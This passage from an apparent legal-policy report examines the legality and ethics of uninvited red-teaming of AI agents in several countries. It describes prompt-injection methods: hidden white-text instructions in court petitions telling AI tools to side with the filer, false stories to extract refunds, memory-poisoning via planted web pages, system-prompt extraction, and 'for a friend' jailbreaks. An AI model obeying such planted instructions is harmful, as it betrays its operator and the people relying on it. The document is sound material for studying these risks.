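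No judge ruled on any of this. After Doximity bought Pathway, OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025, saying it would be more efficient to press those allegations in another case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Six days later OpenEvidence amended its complaint against Doximity, adding Pathway as a defendant and leaving out the trade-secret claim. It may have preferred claims that did not require proof that its rivals had obtained a secret. At the end of October, OpenEvidence and Veracity Health told the court that they had settled (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025)).

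Doximity's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its annual report, reports that in January 2026 the judge dismissed a claim for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property and usually requires some harm to it. The judge let the CFAA and contract claims go ahead, along with one for unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit at someone else's expense. This early ruling did not mean that OpenEvidence had proved any of its claims. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, reported that the two companies settled in October 2026.

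### Whether tricking a model is improper

Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, say no court has definitively decided whether prompt injection is reverse engineering or an improper means. Based on older cases, they think courts would probably call it improper because it uses deception to make a system reveal what it is supposed to withhold.

In *duPont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over an unfinished chemical plant and took pictures for a client they refused to name. Although they had not trespassed, a federal appeals court held that their conduct was improper because it fell below accepted standards of commercial morality. The court objected to taking a secret by "deviousness" when defenses "are not reasonably available", and DuPont could not reasonably have put a roof over the whole building site.

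An operator often has a cheaper defense. The shoe shop could put its $200 limit in the refund software, where the model has no access to it. But instructions that shape the model's replies have to be given to the model, and nobody knows how to stop prompt injection completely. The comparison with duPont therefore works best for instructions that the agent can't do without.

In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a company let the public look up life-insurance quotes on its website, and its rivals used a bot to copy millions of them. Another appeals court held that this could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote, because the bot collected far more than a person could. It added that an owner's weak protection does not by itself make the taking proper. Bush and Gray conclude that a public chat window does not excuse deceptive prompts either. That seems right, but the court relied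 on the quantity taken, and someone who gets a whole system prompt in one reply has not collected more than a person could. The ruling is more relevant to a tester who runs thousands of automated queries to reconstruct an agent's rules.

Neither case involved lying to a machine. A tester who types "What are your instructions?" has not misrepresented anything, but one who claims to be the shop's engineer has made a false statement, and the shop could argue that lying to its agent is the same as lying to its staff.

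In August 2026 a Connecticut judge sanctioned Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself, for hiding white text in court filings that told any AI reading them to agree with him. The judge found this deliberate and incompatible with good faith, and took away Elliott's right to file electronically. But people in court proceedings owe the court a duty of good faith that a customer does not owe a shop.

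Testers are safer if they work out an agent's rules from its ordinary answers. For example, a tester might ask how the agent would handle refunds of $150, $199 and $201, and note which ones it would refer to a person. This is close to traditional reverse engineering, though the operator's terms may still forbid it.

### How researchers differ from competitors

Trade-secret law has no general exemption for research, but an owner can usually claim less in damages from a researcher than from a competitor. Damages are normally based on what the owner lost or the other side gained. A competitor may gain a great deal by building a stolen prompt into its product, while a researcher who reports the leak privately and deletes the text has probably gained nothing.

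The difference is greater in criminal law. The federal crime of trade-secret theft covers attempts, so a failed extraction can still be a crime. But prosecutors must prove that the person meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner. A dishonest competitor is much more likely to fit that description than an academic.

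Researchers lose much of this advantage if they publish the whole prompt. If they acquired it improperly, publishing it is also misappropriation, and may permanently destroy the secret. A legal immunity protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Suppose the shoe shop's prompt included an instruction to deny refunds that the law requires. The immunity would protect a campaigner who reported this by sending the prompt in confidence to the state attorney general, but it would not cover posting the prompt online.

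### Copyright law and technical locks

Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The work could be software, or a system prompt with enough original writing. A successful plaintiff can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving any loss, so 50 acts would normally cost the tester at least $10,000.

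OpenEvidence included a section 1201 claim in its suit against Pathway. Pathway replied that Mullie had used an ordinary account and could have sent the same prompts without one. It cited a ruling that using a valid login without permission is not circumvention. OpenEvidence dropped the case before the judge ruled.

The Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions to section 1201 every three years. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption to get around protections on generative AI systems so they could study bias and other harmful behavior. The Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, refused it. The Office thought an exemption would not remove the researchers' main obstacle, which was companies' control of their own platforms, including the power to suspend accounts.

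The Office's reasoning is more helpful to testers than its decision. In the passage Pathway quoted, the Office found that section 1201 "does not inhibit" the proposed research where it relies on adversarial prompting or fine-tuning (training a model further). Pathway explained that an adversarial prompt is technically indistinguishable from an ordinary one. The Office therefore refused the researchers an exemption partly because they did not seem to need it. Courts do not have to follow the Office's view, but it is a good argument for someone who only types prompts.

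An exemption for security research is unlikely to help an uninvited tester of an online agent, because it covers only lawfully acquired devices and computers whose owner or operator has authorized the research. The next round of exemptions is due in October 2027.

Automated tests carry more legal risk than typing prompts by hand. Judge Stein ruled in December 2025 that ignoring robots.txt, a file that asks bots to stay away from parts of a website, was not circumvention (Sookman, 2025). But another judge has let most of Reddit's section 1201 claims against a data-scraping company and Perplexity proceed. That judge treated CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) and bot detection as access controls, even though human users could see the same content (Loeb & Loeb, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, 2026). A tester whose script gets past a CAPTCHA to reach the shoe shop's agent may therefore face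 a claim that someone typing the same prompts would not.

### False names and false stories

In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler argue that researchers have little guidance on fraud law. The precautions researchers take to comply with hacking law, section 1201 and terms of service don't necessarily protect them from fraud claims. Tests of AI agents often involve an invented customer or a false story, so this risk is common.

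A civil claim for fraud generally requires a deliberate false statement, someone who relied on it and a resulting loss. Many tests cause no loss. In 1992, ABC reporters used false résumés to get jobs at Food Lion, a supermarket chain, and secretly filmed how it handled food. A jury awarded the chain more than $5.5 million in punitive damages. In 1999, a federal appeals court threw out the fraud verdict because Food Lion had not shown that it lost money by relying on the résumés. The defendants still owed $2 for trespass and disloyalty to an employer. The ruling is encouraging for journalists who test an agent under an invented name, though the legal fees were probably far higher than the final damages.

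Getting a refund is more dangerous because the tester has obtained money. The federal wire-fraud law covers schemes to get money or property through false statements sent over the internet. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not prove that the defendant intended to cause the victim a net financial loss. A tester's plan to return the money would be evidence of good intentions, but it may not be a complete defense. It is safer to stop once the agent has agreed to the refund, before any money moves.

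Using a real person's identity is also riskier than inventing one. California, for example, makes it a crime to impersonate a real person online without consent in order to harm or defraud someone. OpenEvidence accuses Mullie in its complaint of impersonating a Florida professional. Pathway answered that he is a licensed doctor in Canada, had no US number and had otherwise registered under his own name and email address.

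### When a test exposes other people's data

If the refund agent shows a tester another customer's order, that customer may have their own claim against the tester, regardless of what the shop has agreed to.

Most states recognize a claim for intruding on someone's private affairs. The intrusion usually has to be deliberate and highly offensive to a reasonable person. Accidentally seeing one shoe order would rarely qualify, but repeatedly asking a clinic's agent for patients' records might. If a tester gets an agent to open a stranger's email inbox, the stranger may also be able to sue under the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that protects stored messages.

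Publishing private details can lead to a separate claim, although the law gives more protection to publishing matters of legitimate public concern. A newspaper could report that the agent leaked home addresses without printing them. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded call about a public issue but had played no part in recording it. A journalist who receives leaked data from a tester might be able to rely on that case, but a tester who extracted the data unlawfully is in a much weaker position.

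A test can also create legal duties for the operator. Bush and Gray warn that if prompt injection leaks health data covered by HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, the organization must give notice of the breach. So a clinic might have to write to its patients even if the tester deleted the data.

### Microsoft's suit over stolen credentials

In December 2024, Microsoft sued in Virginia over much clearer abuse. It alleged that a group had stolen API keys, which work like passwords for software, from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI service. The group used the keys to sell access to OpenAI's image generator, along with software that helped buyers evade the safety filters. According to Microsoft, people used the service to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

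Microsoft sued under the CFAA, section 1201, federal racketeering law and other laws, and got a court order to seize a website the group used. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Someone who tests the shoe shop's agent from their own account, sells nothing and reports what they find has done almost none of this. But agents sometimes reveal keys, and if the refund agent reveals the shop's key for its AI model, the tester should report the key without using it. Using it even once, to check that it works, would mean entering the developer's system with someone else's credentials.

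## How other countries treat uninvited testing

Anyone with an internet connection can reach most chat agents, so a tester may be subject to the hacking laws of their own country, the country where the operator keeps its data, or both. Few countries have a defense for well-meaning testers who lack permission, and the defenses that exist have conditions written for ordinary software. No court in the countries below appears to have decided whether persuading a chatbot to misbehave counts as hacking.

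### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

In 1988 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, cleared two men who had got into Prince Philip's mailbox on an early online service. Prosecutors had charged them with forgery because Britain had no hacking law. Parliament then passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

Section 1 makes it an offense to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years. Access includes running a program or having data displayed. It is unauthorized if the person has no consent to "access of the kind in question" from someone entitled to control it.

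The offense doesn't require the tester to break through a barrier, cause damage or even succeed. If a tester asks the shoe shop's agent for a stranger's order and the agent refuses, the tester may already have committed it. In *ex parte Allison* (1999), an American Express employee was authorized to open the customer accounts assigned to her, but opened others as well. The House of Lords held that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same kind. By that reasoning, a customer who is allowed to see their own order has no permission to see anyone else's.

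Extracting the system prompt also fits the offense fairly well, because the prompt is stored data and the tester gets the agent to display it. The prosecution would have to prove the tester knew the shop had not consented, which is easier if the agent has already refused.

A jailbreak that only makes the model write something new, such as malware, is a harder case. The tester hasn't retrieved stored data but has still run a program, and the shop or the developer could say it consented only to ordinary use. A court that agreed would let a company's terms of service define a crime. It might hesitate to do that, but the Act has no equivalent of the "gates" test in *Van Buren* to prevent it, and a tester who has read the terms can't easily deny knowing what they forbid.

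Section 3 covers unauthorized acts that impair a computer, hinder access to data or make data less reliable. The person must know that the act is unauthorized, and must either intend the harm or be reckless about it. The maximum sentence is ten years. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent a former employer about five million emails. The court held that a company's implied consent to receive email does not cover messages sent to overwhelm its system. Flooding a chat window with messages could be an offense for the same reason.

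Indirect injection is easier to prosecute under this Act than under US federal law, where lawyers disagree about whether an attacker is responsible for what an innocent person's agent does. Both British offenses apply to people who *cause* a computer to act. Suppose a tester hides instructions on a public page, and a stranger's agent reads them and stores a false returns policy in its memory. The tester has probably caused an unauthorized act that makes data less reliable. A tester who knew that strangers' agents might read the page would struggle to deny being reckless.

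Lying to the agent to get a refund could also be fraud. The Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to a machine, so a tester can't argue that nobody was deceived. Prosecutors must still prove dishonesty and an intent to gain or to cause a loss, which would be difficult if the tester canceled the refund at once and told the shop.

Good motives are no defense under Britain's Computer Misuse Act. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, under the act. After donating to a tsunami appeal, he had worried that the website was fake and tested it by altering the web address to try to reach files outside the public part of the site. The judge expressed regret, fined him £400 and ordered him to pay £600 in costs. By contrast, the Data Protection Act 2018 allows a public interest defense to the offense of obtaining personal data without the consent of the organization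 that controls it.

### The British defense that has yet to arrive

The British government resisted a legal defense for researchers until December 2025. Early that year, the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected two proposed amendments because criminals might use them as a loophole, according to Computer Weekly's *Vallance rejects latest charge to reform UK hacking laws*. In December, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defense for people who find and report flaws and follow certain safeguards, as Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* reported. In May 2026 the government included the reform in its program for the new session of Parliament.

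The UK's planned safeguards are severe, according to people briefed on the plans who spoke to The Record for *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. The defense would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to do the work themselves, without directing anyone else, and stop as soon as they found a flaw. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, which is about 300 people, or 0.4% of the country's cybersecurity workforce.

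A defense on those terms would barely help people who test agents. Sending a prompt to a refund agent is a conversation rather than a scan. Having to stop at the first sign of a flaw also hampers tests of a language model more than tests of a web server, because one success may be a fluke. An accredited researcher who had an AI tool send the prompts might not be testing "personally", and The Record found that the proposals did not address this.

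The government worries that a broader defense would give criminals legal cover. Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the US have looser rules and have not reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, objected that tying the defense to qualifications would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

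In July 2026 members of the House of Lords were again calling for reform, and the government expected to make the change in a forthcoming National Security Bill, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*. Until such a bill becomes law, testers in Britain depend on prosecutors' discretion. One researcher told The Record that they had admitted to a senior police officer that they entered a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told them not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. The officer may be right, but an insurer or a university ethics board is unlikely to accept that assurance as protection.

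### What EU law requires

Directive 2013/40/EU sets minimum standards for hacking laws in nearly all EU countries. Article 3 requires these countries to criminalize intentionally accessing an information system "without right" by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Articles 4 and 5 do the same for seriously disrupting a system and for damaging or altering data.

The directive is clearer than US law about terms of service. Its preamble states that breaking a user policy or terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if that is the only reason the access was unauthorized. A journalist who breaks OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing should therefore not be criminally liable for that alone. But the preamble only guides how courts read the directive, and countries may adopt stricter laws. In Belgium, for example, unauthorized access can be a crime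 even if no security measure was infringed.

Where the law requires that a tester bypass a security measure, a login clearly counts as one, but courts will have to decide whether a model's refusal does. A German case suggests that courts may accept quite weak protections. In 2021 a programmer investigating a fault for a client found a readable password inside software made by the company Modern Solution. The password opened a database with the records of hundreds of thousands of shoppers. The programmer reported the flaw. A court in Jülich later fined him €3,000, and two appeals failed. The courts reasoned that a password protects data even if it is easy to find. A model's refusal is not a password, but testers in Germany can't count on judges to disregard a protection because it is weak.

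A later EU law, the NIS 2 Directive (2022), requires each country to appoint a coordinator that receives reports of flaws and passes them to the companies affected. It only encourages countries to protect people who report flaws, so protection varies by country. Dutch prosecutors and courts consider whether the research served the public interest and went no further than necessary. In 2013 a Dutch court fined the politician Henk Krol €750 for looking at patients' files to expose a clinic's weak security. The court accepted that exposing the problem served the public interest, but found that he had opened more files than he needed and had given the clinic too little time before going to the media.

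### Belgium and Portugal's exemptions

Belgium has protected uninvited researchers by statute since February 2023. Portugal followed with Decree-Law 125/2025, which took effect on April 3, 2026, according to CIBERIA's *New Cybersecurity Law in Portugal*. It exempts acts that would otherwise be crimes, including unauthorized access and interception of data, according to ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025). Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* calls the exemption's rules "strict".

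| Condition | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No intent to defraud or harm | Solely to find flaws that the researcher did not create, and to improve security |
| Payment | No separate rule | No benefit beyond normal professional pay |
| Methods | Only what is necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw | Only what is necessary; no denial-of-service attacks, social engineering, phishing, password theft or malware |
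| Reporting | To the organization and the national cybersecurity center: a short notice within 24 hours, a full report within 72 | Immediately, to the system's owner, the national cybersecurity center and whoever is responsible for any personal data |
| Afterwards | No publication without the center's consent | Data stays confidential; deletion within 10 days of a fix |

Belgium's conditions suit agent testing better than Portugal's. They do not ban any particular method, so a researcher could tell the refund agent a false story if that was necessary to confirm the flaw. Some Belgian bodies, such as the intelligence services, require a written agreement before testing. Portugal bans social engineering, which might rule out lying to an agent or might cover only lies to people. Portugal's rule on payment also makes it risky for a bounty hunter to test a shop uninvited and then ask for a reward.

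Both countries protect only people who look for security flaws, much as the US Justice Department's policy does. A campaigner who sent hundreds of messages to show that an agent refuses refunds more often to people who write poor English could not safely rely on either exemption. A journalist might qualify in Belgium but would need the cybersecurity center's consent before publishing details of a flaw, which is a serious restriction if the operator is a government agency.

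Germany's justice ministry proposed a similar exemption in November 2024. Under its draft law, access would not be unauthorized if the person intended to find a security flaw and report it, and the access was necessary to find it. The person could report to the system's operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity agency. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and the draft lapsed. The next coalition promised in 2025 to give security researchers legal certainty while preventing abuse. A tester in Germany would need to check whether parliament has acted on that promise, because the coalition agreement itself gives no legal protection.

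### The AI Act's code and outside evaluators

In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice under its AI Act for companies that make general-purpose models. It is the closest thing in EU rules to a safe harbor written for AI. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also agree not to retaliate against those evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing what they find. The ban on technical retaliation should prevent companies from suspending an evaluator's account, which HackerOne's safe-harbor text does not expressly prohibit.

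In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse people's data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta refused.

The promise protects only evaluators whom the company has accepted under its own published criteria, which excludes a stranger with an ordinary account. The chapter also applies only to developers of the most powerful models, so it doesn't bind the shoe shop, and a developer that signs it makes no promise on the shop's behalf. The code therefore helps people who test Claude or GPT by arrangement, but not people who test the thousands of agents that other companies have built on those models.

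### Japan's narrower definition

Japan's Act on Prohibition of Unauthorized Computer Access (1999) defines the offense more precisely than British law does. A person commits it by using someone else's password or other identification code over a network, or by entering information or a command that gets around a restriction such a code would normally lift. The maximum penalty is three years in prison or a fine of ¥1 million. A model's refusal to write malware is not a restriction that an identification code would lift, so a simple jailbreak seems to fall outside the Act.

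Another customer's order is different because it is behind a login. A prompt that gets the agent to open that order looks like a command that evades the restriction.

A 2005 case makes the legality of extracting the system prompt less certain than it first appears. A researcher at Kyoto University altered the input to a copyright association's web form, obtained a file with the personal details of about 1,200 people, and showed the flaw at a conference. He argued that no password protected that route. The Tokyo District Court convicted him anyway, because the association's staff needed a password to reach the file in the normal way. It gave him a suspended sentence of eight months. The shop's staff probably also need a password to read or edit the system prompt, so a prosecutor could argue that a customer who extracts it through the chat window has evaded that password.

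### The hidden text in a Brazilian petition

On May 12, 2026, a labor court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, fined two lawyers about R$84,000 ($16,500), a tenth of the value of the claim, for an indirect prompt injection and reported them to the bar association. Their petition contained white text on a white background that told any AI tool reading it to contest the petition only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. Galileu, an AI system that helps Brazil's labor judges draft decisions, detected the text and blocked it. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, calls the case Brazil's first public precedent for punishing lawyers for prompt injection.

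Accounts differ about which AI tools the lawyers were targeting. Bush and Gray say the text was designed to manipulate Galileu. Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026) describes an attempt to make any AI tool used in the case prepare a weak defense. The second account fits the wording better, because opposing counsel, not the judge, contests a petition. But Galileu and opposing counsel's tools were both possible targets, and the judge could find that the lawyers had acted in bad faith without knowing which tool would read the text.

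The ruling concerns cheating in a live case, not testing. The lawyers hid the instruction and stood to win money for their client if it worked. Nothing suggests they planned to tell anyone about the flaw. They also owed the court a duty of good faith, as the Connecticut litigant Matthew Elliott did. A researcher could test whether Galileu resists hidden text by asking the court to run it on a mock petition, with no real worker or employer affected.

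Brazilian courts are treating such cases severely. A week before the ruling, CIJMG (2026), a center that advises judges in the state of Minas Gerais, recommended punishing intentional hidden prompts and reporting them to the bar and prosecutors. In July the courts of another state, Acre, endorsed that advice in *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Acre, 2026), which describes hidden prompts as a new form of bad-faith litigation. Neither recommendation is about researchers, but anyone who tests with real court filings should expect the same treatment.

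The judge also held that the lawyers broke their duty when they inserted the command, whether or not it worked. That ruling concerned conduct in litigation, and criminal laws vary in how they treat failed attempts. Section 1 of Britain's Act covers them, because intent is enough. The EU directive requires countries to punish attempts to disrupt systems or damage data, but not attempts at illegal access. Germany's and Japan's main offenses of illegal access don't cover attempts. A tester whose prompts all fail therefore faces more legal risk in Britain than in Germany or Japan.

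### A test that crosses three countries

Suppose Lotte, a researcher in Ghent, Belgium, wants to test the refund agent of a shoe shop in Leeds, England. The shop built the agent on a model from a developer in California. She writes to the shop for permission, hears nothing and goes ahead. First she cites a returns policy she made up, and the agent agrees to refund her two-year-old boots. She cancels the refund before any money moves. Then she asks for a stranger's order, and the agent shows her a name and address.

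Belgian law applies because she acted in Belgium. To keep the law's protection, she has to send short notices to the shop and the Belgian cybersecurity center within 24 hours, and a full report within 72 hours. One order is enough to prove the leak. Opening ten more to see whether the trick was reliable would probably go beyond what was necessary. The false refund is harder to classify, because the shop might call it a weakness in its refund process rather than a flaw in its software.

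The Belgian exemption has no effect on British prosecutors. The Computer Misuse Act applies to someone abroad if the data they tried to reach was on a computer in Britain. If the shop keeps its orders on a server in Leeds, Lotte may have committed the section 1 offense. If it rents space in a data center in Dublin, neither she nor the data was in Britain, so Britain may have no jurisdiction over that offense. Irish law would then matter instead, and it exempts people who have a "reasonable excuse". Lotte can't tell from the shop's website which of these cases applies to her.

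If Britain wanted to prosecute Lotte, it would need Belgium to hand her over. Under the surrender rules in the trade agreement between Britain and the EU, an offense with a two-year maximum normally qualifies for surrender only if the same conduct is also a crime in Belgium. Lotte could argue that her conduct is not a crime there because of the exemption. That might prevent her surrender, but she would still be at risk whenever she traveled to Britain.

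The developer is the least likely of the three to cause her trouble. The shop's website never mentioned the developer, so she probably never accepted its terms, and her messages did not try to defeat its safeguards. US hacking law could apply if the agent ran on American computers, though the stranger's order belonged to the shop and she did no damage. The developer could still press the shop to block her. If the same trick worked on other companies' agents, she would have good reason to tell the developer too, but the Belgian center's control over publication might limit what she could say publicly.

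Her position would be worse if she and the shop swapped countries. A tester in Leeds who did the same things to a shop in Ghent would be subject to the Computer Misuse Act because she acted in Britain. A British court could convict her even if she met every Belgian condition, including the 24-hour notice.

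## Weighing public benefit against harm to operators and users

Lotte's test might be lawful in Belgium and a crime in Britain, so she can't use the law to decide whether it was a good idea. A tester without an invitation still has to judge whether the public is likely to gain enough to justify the harm to the operator and the risk to its customers.

### What uninvited tests have achieved

The US consumer group PIRG's annual toy report (PIRG, 2025), released in November 2025, had the quickest effect. PIRG's researchers had talked to Kumma, a chatbot teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. The bear told them how to find and light matches and discussed sex in depth, as Veltman (2025) reported in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*. Veltman describes individual answers and gives no failure rate, but even a few such answers matter in a toy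 for small children. Within about a week, OpenAI, whose GPT-4o was the bear's default model, suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy told PIRG that it had stopped selling all its products during a safety audit, according to Futurism.

Neither measure lasted long. Futurism reported that by the end of November FoloToy was selling the bear again and letting customers choose between two newer OpenAI models. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* calls the pause "a choice" and adds that PIRG found the bear "better behaved" on a second test. In December two US senators wrote to FoloToy and five other makers of AI toys, according to the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026). In the letter, which the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn published, they also objected to the data such toys collect. OpenAI's spokesperson told Veltman that the company monitors how businesses use its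 models, but it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG's report, which is fairly good evidence that its own checks had missed the problem.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that X sued, works on a larger scale. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* explains that in 2025 its researchers set up three ChatGPT accounts in the names of invented 13-year-olds. When ChatGPT refused a question on a topic such as drugs or self-harm, they could easily get an answer by claiming it was for a friend or a presentation. They also sent prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's API, the connection that programmers use, and judged 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) harmful, according to CommBox's *Fake friend*. That figure is weaker evidence about teenagers than it looks, because API requests don't come from a 13-year-old's account or pass through the ChatGPT app.

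OpenAI replied that its work on the problem was ongoing, PBS reported. The company introduced parental controls that September and began to predict users' ages in January 2026, according to The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids*. CCDH's report may have contributed to these changes. But the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in the same month the report came out, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

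In November and December 2025, CCDH and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys who seemed to be planning shootings, bombings or assassinations, and tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots. They hinted at violence in two messages and asked for help in the next two, as Gizmodo described, without using elaborate tricks. About 75% of the responses gave some help and 12% discouraged the attack, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, and only Claude discouraged the boys reliably. With 72 responses per chatbot, or 720 in total, any one chatbot's rate could easily be off by ten percentage points. The results can distinguish Claude from the worst performers but can't rank the chatbots in the middle.

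The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* reports that Meta told CNN it had made a "fix", which it did not describe, and that Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's responses. An outsider could check either claim only by rerunning the test.

The public benefit of testing Doctronic, a telehealth company, is harder to judge. In January 2026 Mindgard, a British firm that sells AI-testing tools, gave Doctronic's public chatbot made-up news from regulators. The chatbot then tripled the usual dose of the painkiller OxyContin and recommended methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). Mindgard's chief product officer called it one of the easiest targets of their career, but Axios doesn't say how many attempts Mindgard made. Mindgard wrote to Doctronic's support desk twice, and the desk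 closed each ticket within days.

The story got attention because Utah was using Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor's direct sign-off. Mindgard had not tested that system. According to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Doctronic replied that the Utah version can only renew drugs a patient already takes, from a list of 190 that excludes OxyContin. Mindgard's founder said the firm couldn't prove or disprove that a separate version existed. A user who feeds false news to a medical chatbot mostly misleads themselves, since the effect lasts for one session. Axios raised the more worrying possibility that false information could end up in a summary that a doctor relies on.

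Utah's AI office called this kind of stress-testing "valuable" but kept the program. In April the state's medical licensing board urged officials to suspend it, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The board's letter came about a month after Mindgard's findings, but its main complaint was that nobody had consulted the board's 11 doctors. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Mindgard's test informed the public argument, but it isn't clear that it changed anything.

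Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, found several flaws in the customer chatbot of Eurostar, the cross-Channel train operator. Eurostar had not commissioned the work, and the firm reported the flaws under Eurostar's disclosure policy. Eurostar fixed them and said that the chatbot had never had access to customers' accounts, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. The testers say Eurostar told them that their actions could look like blackmail (SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025)).

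### How far legal fear deters testers

If people avoid testing because they fear the law, the public loses findings like PIRG's, but this loss is hard to measure because tests that never happen leave no record. In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) set out to measure how legal risks affect the testing of traditional software, because skeptics could dismiss the known legal actions as anecdotes. Most of the evidence about AI is still anecdotal.

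In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) said that researchers without connections to the leading labs feared losing their accounts, and perhaps future jobs at the companies they tested. A Lawfare article based on interviews with researchers reports that people remain uncertain even where a risk has diminished, because many of the improvements depend on informal decisions or nonbinding guidance. The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research is an example of nonbinding guidance.

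Researchers sometimes face legal action. *Research Threats*, a log kept by Disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, includes a case from Columbus, Ohio. After a ransomware group attacked the city, officials sued a researcher who had told reporters what the stolen data contained, seeking damages and a restraining order. Because the log covers only threats, it doesn't show how many researchers received no response or were thanked.

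The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), a Canadian study, left out sexual material involving children because of its legal status. Few people would want amateurs to test for such material, but leaving it untested is a serious omission. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved bodies do this testing.

### What tests have cost other people

Published accounts of uninvited AI tests contain very little information about what the tests cost the operator. Testers write many of these accounts and never see the operator's bills, and operators have little reason to publicize a weakness. The best figure for computing costs is still the roughly 8 cents per attempt that Fernando Irarrázaval paid, though he had invited the attacks. Staff time probably costs more, but nobody seems to have measured it.

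Tests can also take up the time of companies that aren't being tested. For *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), researchers had an AI agent submit an iPhone app to Apple's App Store. The app reached the store with a sound switch that did nothing. The researchers thought their instructions might have encouraged the agent to invent data instead of asking for help. They told Apple's security team four weeks before publishing. The harm was probably trivial, but thousands of such experiments would burden Apple's reviewers.

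The clearest documented harms come from tests of ordinary software. Henk Krol opened patients' files, and the Kyoto researcher obtained a file of personal details. Both wanted to expose weak security, but they also intruded on the privacy of the people whose data they accessed.

In 2024, Nick Percoco, the security chief of the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, announced that self-described researchers had found a way to credit their accounts with deposits they had never completed. One of them proved the flaw with a $4 credit, but they went on to withdraw nearly $3 million. CertiK, a security company, acknowledged that its staff were responsible, said they had been testing whether Kraken's alarms would go off, and returned the money. Even by CertiK's account, most of the risk came after the $4 credit had proved the flaw.

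Criminals can pass as researchers too, sometimes with the victim's help. In 2016 two hackers took data about 57 million Uber riders and drivers and demanded payment. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. The hackers later pleaded guilty to federal crimes, and a jury convicted Uber's former security chief over the cover-up. Companies that know of this case may be too quick to suspect testers such as Pen Test Partners of blackmail, which is unfair but not irrational.

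### The operator's right to refuse

An operator pays for its agent and is responsible for what it does, so it can reasonably object when strangers experiment on it. It may also know things that a tester doesn't, for example that a burst of odd messages will alert an engineer in the middle of the night. The objection is strong when a test uses up the operator's money or reaches its internal systems, but much weaker when the operator mainly wants to keep the result quiet. A shop that invites the public to question its agent can't expect to control who records the answers. FoloToy lost sales because of what its bear said to PIRG, but it had no right to sales that parents would have refused had they known what the bear might say.

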